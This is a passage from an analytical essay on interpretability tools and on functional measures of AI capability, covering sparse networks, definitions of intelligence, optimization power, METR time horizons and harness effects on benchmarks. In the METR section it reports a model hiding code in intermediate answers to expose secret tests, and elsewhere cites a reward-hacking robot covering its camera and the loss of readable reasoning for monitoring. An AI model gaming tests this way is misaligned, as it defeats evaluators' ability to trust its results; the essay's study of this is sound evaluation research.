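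Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between the two, so that people could use the sparse network to read the ordinary one. Their results are preliminary.

Even in a sparse network, each mechanism the team studied closely took a researcher about a day. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, asked in a comment on leogao's forum post about the work (2025) how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

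### Turning networks into code

A more ambitious idea is to turn a trained network into an ordinary program. A tool called Tracr already does the reverse, converting programs into Transformers whose weights people can read because they know the program.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, take a small step in the harder direction. For a given weight, they ask a language model to write a short Python function that says when the weight matters. One such function might say that it matters after words like "shouted" and "called". They then switch the weight off everywhere except where the function says it matters, and calculate

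recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀) / (E_off − E₀)

Here E₀ is the network's normal prediction error, E_off is its error with the weight off everywhere, and E_f is its error with the weight on only where the function applies. If these were 2.00, 2.10 and 2.01, the recovery would be 0.9. To pass, a function needs a recovery of at least 0.75. The recovery must also be at most 0.25 when the weight is on only where the function doesn't apply, and the function can't apply to more than half of the text.

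On text that the language model had not seen, about 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse network had a short description that passed reliably. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary network, only 0.4% did. This supports the claim that sparse networks are easier to read, though most of the sparse network's working weights still had no short description that passed. The functions also describe when a weight matters rather than what it does, so people couldn't run them in place of the network.

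A complete translation of a network into code wouldn't necessarily be clear. Networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, can learn to do it by adding waves. A faithful translation would be much harder to follow than the obvious program, which adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if necessary. For a task like recognising photographs, no obvious program exists. A network with 100 million weights might become five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. Reading them could take a whole career, and the reader might understand them little better than the weights.

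Supporters of code can reply that people don't have to read all of it. Software can prove things about code more easily than about a neural network, and can rewrite code into a simpler form that provably does the same thing. For example, a checker could prove that the variable x81732 never exceeds 10, even if no one knows what x81732 stands for. If the program searches through plans, engineers can also limit how far ahead it searches.

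This reply is fairly convincing for narrow properties but less so for the machine's behaviour as a whole, because someone still has to connect x81732 to something in the world before the proof is useful. Nobody knows how far ahead a machine must look to find a dangerous plan, and some dangerous plans may be simpler than the useful ones. Rewriting can't remove all the detail, since a program that recognises tens of thousands of kinds of object has to contain a lot of information about them.

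### Cognitive emulation

The AI company Conjecture proposed another approach in 2023, called cognitive emulation, which is to build systems that reason roughly as people do, in steps people can follow, and that have known limits. A user could see how such a system reached a conclusion and would have a fair idea of the mistakes it might make, as they would with a human colleague.

Conjecture was aiming for roughly human abilities. A system built this way might still outperform people by taking more steps or taking them faster, making it what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. But it couldn't use effective nonhuman methods, such as Haiku's way of adding or much of AlphaZero's chess.

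The steps themselves are a bigger problem. If trained networks carry them out, people can read the messages passed between steps without knowing what happens inside each one. The system is then readable only if those messages include all the important reasoning, and the results for Astra suggest that developers can't assume they do.

### Full explanations or useful tools

Gao and colleagues hold the ambitious view of interpretability, that the ultimate goal is to understand a model's computations fully. They study tiny mechanisms in complete detail because a partial explanation may depend on simplifications that hide what the network does. The best argument for this view is that a harmful mechanism could be in a part of the network nobody has explained.

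Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued in late 2025 for a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose concrete tasks, such as detecting a hidden goal, and judge methods by how much they help. Full reverse engineering still seemed a long way off, and partial methods were already useful. Testing methods on tasks also guards against explanations that sound good but are wrong. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more critical in their May 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, doubting that systems as complex as large networks can be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand.

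For now, the pragmatists have the stronger case. The Jacobian lens can reveal a suspicious signal even though it misses most of the network, and researchers can check the signal by suppressing it. Like tests, partial tools can give people a reason to reject a machine by revealing a harmful plan. But the ambitious researchers are right that these tools can't establish that a machine is safe, because it could have a harmful plan in the parts that people can't read.

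AI may narrow the gap by doing much of the reading. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim already use a language model to write their descriptions, and they don't have to trust it, because a wrong description will usually fail the test. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that in future it may be enough for features to make sense to an AI. But if people can't follow the resulting explanation, they will have checked it without understanding it, and they will still depend on whether someone chose the right tests.

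### Are more capable models harder to read?

*If Anyone Builds It* reports that researchers in the 1980s sometimes printed out all the weights of a small network and studied them on paper until they found out why it wasn't working. Nobody could do that with a modern language model, whose makers have much better tools but also far more to explain.

Ameisen and colleagues used the same method on two models of different ability, which gives some idea of how these two changes compare. The figures below are for the largest set of features they trained for each model.

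| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features trained | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reproducing the neurons' output | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The more capable model needed more features and still had almost twice the error. Yet some of its parts were easier to read. The patterns in its addition features were clearer, and it more often used the same features for the same idea in English, French and Chinese. So as models improve, their individual concepts may become clearer while the model as a whole becomes harder to explain. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger one might have needed more features than the team had the resources to use.

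When developers began training models to reason at length in writing, people gained a new way to monitor them, but part of that gain has since been lost. People can probably read more inside a given network than they could in 2021, but they can read a smaller share of what the most capable networks do. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured it with the same test over time.

Designs that are harder to read can also be cheaper to run. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a more efficient design that passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more calculation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work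 on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning readable. Without a shared standard, a company that kept its models readable would bear an extra cost that its competitors could avoid.

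## Describing machines by what they achieve instead of by "intelligence"

A functional description covers what a machine can achieve and leaves out how it works, so people can give one without examining the machine's inner workings. For example, a spectator who has never seen Stockfish's code can say that it beats every human at chess. Such a description may also be more useful than calling the machine "intelligent", because people use that word in many conflicting ways.

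### Why the word causes trouble

Experts have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses many that psychologists and AI researchers have proposed. Lewis Terman, who developed an American version of the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but that leaves abstract thinking undefined. V. A. C. Henmon's definition included the knowledge a person possesses, which might make a library intelligent. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". By that standard, a young child who learns quickly could be more intelligent than an adult who can do far more. Human intelligence tests don't provide a definition that works for machines either, since some of them include remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer.

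The word "intelligence" also has flattering associations. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite studies in which laypeople linked intelligence with being creative, careful and socially competent, and with not being dishonest or unreliable. They suggest that people feel positively about intelligence and so assume it comes with other good traits. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, for instance, argued that machines may turn out more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. But that correlation may depend on human brains and societies. Intelligent people often have better ways to earn a living than crime, for example, which is no reason to expect a machine to be moral.

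Consciousness is another source of confusion. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a machine could behave just like a person and still lack a mind. So a discussion of whether a machine could run a power grid can turn into a debate about whether it has experiences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, avoids this by stipulating that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave. He points out that a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

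### Turing's test

In 1950, Turing similarly proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably do so. People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on whether a judge guessed right.

Block objected that a machine could pass the test by looking up its replies in an enormous table, which nobody would call intelligent. If a conversation could be any string of 500 characters from a set of 30 symbols, the table might need 30⁵⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁷³⁸. Nobody could build it, but Block only needed it to be logically possible. The objection is good if the test is supposed to detect a mind, but it barely weakens a functional description, because the table would do everything the conversation required.

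A bigger problem for superhuman machines is that the test rewards resemblance to people, so they could pass only by hiding the abilities that make them superhuman. A machine that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it isn't human, so it has to pretend to be slow, and perhaps make typing mistakes. Legg and Hutter mention a human who failed such a test after a judge decided that nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

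### Engines, prediction and steering

An engine turns some other kind of energy into motion. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamsters in wheels all do this, although they have almost nothing in common inside. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this analogy for intelligence. It counts anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, and divides that work into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about chosen outcomes. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual can, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, although they work differently from each other and from a brain.

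Predictions can be scored objectively, but the obvious scoring rule rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is grey. If she reports those probabilities honestly, she scores an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she claims to be certain of blue, her average rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

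Scoring by the logarithm of the probability solves the problem. If she gives blue a probability of q, she can expect a score of

0.8 · log q + 0.2 · log(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.8, so honesty is the best strategy. Claiming certainty now risks an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total however people divide up the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the sky is blue and, if it is, a 50% chance that the ground is dry. Her probability for both together is 40%. Since log 0.8 + log 0.5 = log 0.4, she gets the same score whether someone asks her about both at once or one at a time.

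Steering toward an outcome can't be scored against a single standard, as prediction can, because different agents can aim for different outcomes. Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If each orders a pizza and gets pineapple, Bob has steered well and Alice badly. Skilled predictors with the same information tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but two equally skilled generals may be trying to defeat each other.

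Yudkowsky and Soares support this division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It shows that if someone's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, they choose as if they had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and were maximising the average utility. The conditions don't restrict which outcomes get high numbers. But the theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem fits the division better because it derives beliefs as well as utilities from a person's choices.

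Prediction and steering differ, but less sharply than they seem to. The logarithmic rule is a way to grade answers, but someone still has to choose the questions. If one forecaster is better at weather and another at elections, the winner depends on how many questions there are of each kind. Steering toward different goals also takes some of the same skills, since an instructor can teach people to drive wherever they want to go. And a good predictor may have to steer, for example to carry out an experiment. This affects whether anyone could build a machine that only predicts.

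### Optimization power

Yudkowsky had proposed a way to measure steering in 2008, in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. It counts how small a target the machine has hit:

optimization power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

"Good" here means good by the machine's own preferences. If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the machine reached, its optimization power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, gives the example of a machine that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the machine scores 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

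To measure a machine's achievement in bits, someone has to supply a ranking of the outcomes and a baseline for how likely each one was without the machine. Suppose the top-ranked outcome is a ball landing in one particular hole out of 1,024, and the machine gets it there. If every hole was equally likely without the machine, it has achieved 10 bits. But if the table slopes so that half of all balls roll into that hole anyway, it has achieved only 1 bit.

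Treating all outcomes as equally likely can give absurd results outside games. Randomly rearranging the atoms of a tidy kitchen would almost never produce a kitchen, so a machine that prefers tidy kitchens would get an enormous score for doing nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default distribution, which can be what people expect to happen if the machine doesn't act. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests comparing the machine with a reference agent, which could be one that never interferes. Both suggestions make much more sense for machines that act in the world, but they require people to predict what would have happened without the machine.

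The ranking is also a problem, because people can invent one to fit any outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so a mind that had wanted exactly that sequence would have shown 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky's answer is that a goal has to explain more bits than it takes to describe. An arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits to describe, so calling it somebody's goal explains nothing extra. "All heads" takes far fewer, but a coin that always lands heads is an even simpler explanation. Attributing a goal is useful when people can predict the result but not the steps, as when a grandmaster plays a beginner.

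A machine's power is how much it could do, whatever its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that measuring power doesn't always avoid the ranking, because people can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. For example, control of a bank and control of a shipyard each make possible things that the other doesn't, so which one gives a machine more power depends on its goals.

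A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals, so high optimization power doesn't always come from intelligence. A billionaire who pays for a bridge achieves as unlikely a goal as the engineer who designs it. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means achieving unlikely goals in many different areas with few resources, rather than as optimization power alone.

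### Dividing by resources

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon turned the "efficient" part into a ratio in 2012:

intelligence = optimization power / resources used

To calculate it, somebody has to decide which resources count and how to add them up. Suppose two machines each achieve 20 bits. One takes an hour and uses ten kilowatt-hours, while the other takes ten hours and uses one kilowatt-hour. The first is ten times as intelligent as the second if only time counts, but a tenth as intelligent if only energy counts.

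The ratio also makes the same method look worse on harder tasks. If a machine makes N random attempts and keeps the best, it will typically reach about a one-in-N outcome, which is worth log₂ N bits. With 1,024 attempts it gets about 10 bits, and with 1,048,576 it gets about 20. The bits per attempt fall by a factor of 512, though the machine is no less intelligent. So the ratio compares machines fairly only when their tasks are equally hard.

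Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence shouldn't include limits on resources, which they call "either superfluous, or wrong". They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They do think efficiency is an important goal for AI research. Their position seems right to me. We need to know a machine's total ability to judge how much it can change the world, and its running cost to judge how many such machines people could afford to run.

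### Legg and Hutter's measure

Optimization power describes how well a machine did on one occasion. Legg and Hutter wanted a single number for how well a machine achieves goals across a wide range of environments. In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Each environment defines what earns a reward, so a list of environments is also a list of goals.

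The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more.

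The weighting penalises specialists such as chess programs. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to a machine's score. An environment with a 20-bit program would count about 10²⁹⁵ times as much. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation.

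More flexible agents do better. In another environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much bigger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting. The basic learner usually rests because it considers only the next reward, while an agent that looks two steps ahead climbs.

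AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It predicts the results of its actions much as Solomonoff induction would and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each one and weighting the results by program length. The score also depends on which programming language is chosen to measure those lengths. Changing the language could shorten one environment's program by 20 bits, which would multiply its weight by about a million. Deep Blue would score much higher in a language with a one-letter command for chess. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly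 intelligent machines, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution to this problem.

They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent agent should expect simple explanations to be right more often, so a test should on average reward it for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this argument. The regularities that Goldblum and colleagues found in real data give some reason to favour simplicity when making predictions, but it doesn't follow that the simplest environments should count most. Curing a particular disease, for example, is surely a complicated task, so on its own it would barely affect a machine's score.

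Muehlhauser and Helm instead object that the measure covers only agents that seek reward. People want machines to achieve things in the world, and a machine can earn reward without doing so. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows a clean floor could earn a lot of reward by covering the camera with a picture of a clean floor. They also object that the framework treats the agent as separate from the physical world, so its calculations use no resources.

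The measure doesn't yet show where "superhuman" begins, because nobody knows what score a person would get. Legg and Hutter suspect that people are quite specialised, since much of the brain deals with signals from human senses. A person might not score much higher than some learning programs.

### "Superoptimizer"

Muehlhauser and Helm replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" so that readers wouldn't imagine a machine as a wise professor. A superoptimizer is a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, it will be very good at producing paperclips. The term doesn't imply that the machine is conscious, that it will be honest about what it is doing, that it will decide it has made enough, or that a moral argument will change its mind.

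Replacing "intelligence" with "optimizer" removes some misleading associations but may add others. "Optimizer" suggests a machine that pursues one fixed goal to the limit. A superhuman machine could instead have many conflicting goals, or do whatever its users ask and then stop. Whichever word we use, we need a separate argument to establish whether it would behave like the paperclip machine.

### Chalmers's argument without a scale of intelligence

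Some arguments seem to depend on the word "intelligence". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". This reasoning seems to require ranking every person and machine on a single scale.

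Chalmers restates the argument using two specific capacities. The first, G, helps a system create other systems with even more of it, as programming ability might. The second, H, is something people care about that tends to rise with G, such as some kind of scientific reasoning.

Let G(x) be the programming ability of system x, and let G′(x) be the highest programming ability of any system that x could create. Chalmers makes two assumptions about G:

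- People can create a system with more programming ability than they have themselves.
- If one system has r times the programming ability of another, its G′ is at least r times as high too.

Suppose people have an ability of 1 and can create a machine with an ability of 1.1. That machine can then create one at least 1.1 times as able as the best machine we can create, which gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After n generations, ability is at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 in the 49th generation. If a high enough G always brings any given level of H, then H will also go far beyond the human level. This assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build successors, stops the machines from using their abilities.

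Stating the argument this way makes it easier to see how it could fail. Each improvement might be smaller than the last. If the first is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, ability levels off at about 21% above where it started. The capacities also might not rise together. Chalmers doubts that better design skills would make a system happier, though they might help it create happy systems. He calls the extent of such correlations an open question.

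Chalmers's argument no longer needs one scale that covers every ability, which is a real improvement. It still needs a meaningful scale for at least one capacity, because it relies on ratios such as "1.1 times the ability", and someone has to define what it means to program 10% better. Chalmers notes that the original version could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The same is true of programming ability. On a logarithmic scale, the sequence above rises by equal steps, so each step is a smaller proportion of the total than the one before, and his second assumption fails.

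### Whether to keep the word

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the word "intelligence" in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement. They point out that over 30 years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. Something about human brains explains this difference, and a name for it is useful even before anyone fully understands it. People likewise had a word for fire, and could be killed by it, long before chemists explained it. But Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to describe what a machine can do rather than how it does it, so their disagreement with Muehlhauser and Helm is mostly about which word will mislead people less.

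People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the word "intelligent" can summarise many of a person's abilities. Machines have often broken this pattern. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Calling Deep Blue intelligent encourages people to expect abilities it doesn't have, so it is less misleading to say that it beat the world champion at chess.

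A list of what a machine has done doesn't show how well it would do tasks that nobody has tried. If the abilities of some kind of machine rise and fall together, a word for the general ability, such as "intelligence", lets people predict how well those machines will do new tasks. So the word's usefulness for machines depends partly on evidence about whether their abilities are related in this way.

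In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a blogger called XiXiDu makes the more basic complaint that the word "intelligence" explains nothing. He takes the claim that superhuman intelligence could use the internet to gain the means to manipulate physical objects, and argues that it would convey just as much with "magic" in place of "intelligence". The complaint applies equally to functional terms like "optimization power", because people who measure a machine's power by how often it wins can't then explain its wins by its power.

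One reply in the comments compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying a cheetah won a race because it was fast doesn't explain how its muscles work, but it does rule out a head start. Saying General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out a bigger army or better weapons. This is a good reply when people have independent evidence of the ability, such as earlier races. It also shows how little the explanation helps an engineer, who can't make a machine safer or faster just by knowing it is powerful.

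Another commenter asks how anyone could tell an able general from a lucky one. Among generals of equal ability who each fight four evenly matched battles, about one in 16 will win all four by luck. If half of all generals were good enough to always win, a general with four wins would have a 94% chance of being one of them. If only one in 100 were that good, the chance would be about 14%. Eight wins would raise it to about 72%, but they would still be evidence only about the kinds of battle he had fought.

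## What functional measurements capture and what they miss

A machine's test scores are direct evidence only about the kinds of tasks it has faced. Several groups have still tried to turn functional descriptions into measurements. The best-known schemes measure the length of the tasks a machine can do, the range of work it does well, its scores on a list of abilities, or its effect on the economy.

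### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires people with about five years' relevant experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

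P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

METR's time-horizon estimates cover a wide range of ability, with about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers. An employee who knew the project would probably be faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a machine can do 12 hours of an employee's work.

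Time horizons also work better for machines that do what people can do. A task has a length only if somebody has finished it or can estimate how long it would take, so the scale can't include a proof that no mathematician could find.

### Breadth, abilities and economic effect

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades machines by how well they perform, either at a single task or at most cognitive work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine about as capable as people at most cognitive work. An Emerging machine is about as good as an unskilled person. A Competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, an Expert one the top 10% and a Virtuoso one the top 1%, while a Superhuman one beats everybody. The paper rates Deep Blue a Virtuoso and AlphaZero Superhuman at their narrow tasks, but ChatGPT only Emerging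 at general work. It leaves others to decide which tasks should make up "most cognitive work", and a machine's grade could depend on that choice.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics and working memory, each worth ten points. They took the list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. A machine that matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities scores 100% and counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

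GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such gaps can make the total score misleading, since a machine could score 90% and still be like a person with amnesia. The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 of the 100 points and the other weights shrank to make room, GPT-5 would score about 44%.

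OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by work instead of abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what employers and governments want to know, but which work is valuable changes over time. Most people farmed in 1800, so by that year's standards, today's tractors and combine harvesters would nearly qualify as AGI if they didn't need drivers.

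In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody needs to design a test for this, but people can be sure that a machine meets the definition only after it has changed the world.

The schemes can disagree completely about the same machine. Two examples are AlphaZero's chess player and a hypothetical machine whose makers keep it in the laboratory, even though it does all cognitive work better than the best people.

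| Scheme | AlphaZero (chess) | The machine in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Can't attempt the tasks | Longer than METR can measure |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, narrow | Superhuman, general |
| Ability profile | About 0% | 100% |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | AGI, if most valuable work is cognitive |
| Transformative AI | No | Not unless it changes the world |

The ability profile scores the machine in the laboratory at 100%, the same as a well-educated adult. So it is good for finding what a machine still lacks, but it can't measure how far a machine exceeds people.

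### What counts as success

A score also depends on how the evaluators treat cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. For example, in its intermediate answers, Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests its final answer had to pass.

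METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval was so wide when cheating was left out because several of the long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

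METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer, who wants the work done properly. But finding a hidden flaw in a computer system is also an ability, and it may matter more to anyone worried about what a machine could do against people's wishes. No single number can measure both this ability and the ability to do the work properly.

Even without cheating, the figures are very uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because it solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence of where its ability ends. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more.

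The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the ratios between them. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do.

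A more basic objection is that METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's admission that this makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for judgement. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether machines will replace large numbers of workers.

He goes too far, because programmers do many tasks with checkable answers, but AI does look less impressive on tests that rely on human judges. In November 2026 METR released an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The newest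 models came close, though, and METR rated them "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's and that the gap is growing. This evidence is weaker than a controlled test because companies choose which data to release.

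### Where the machine ends

A language model can't play a game or repair a program by itself. It needs a harness, software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. A test therefore measures the model and the harness together.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories.

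| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. OpenAI had found something similar with the earlier model Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that gain to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history.

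Comparisons between models can go wrong if they ignore the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That suggests a 13-fold improvement, but the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra's best score was 62.7%, about eight times Sol's.

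ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI's choice is also reasonable, since people who play a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It seems best to say which harness produced a score and to use the one that suits the question. Judging how dangerous a model might be requires knowing what it could do with the best harness anyone could build, which may not exist yet. A low score with one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

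With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### What an average hides

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. But their success varied greatly with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A manager who knew only the average could assign them work they usually fail at.

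METR found the same unevenness within a narrow range of task lengths. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These weak spots show up in ordinary testing, but others appear only when somebody looks for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The adversary won more than 97% of the games, even though KataGo was playing at a superhuman level.

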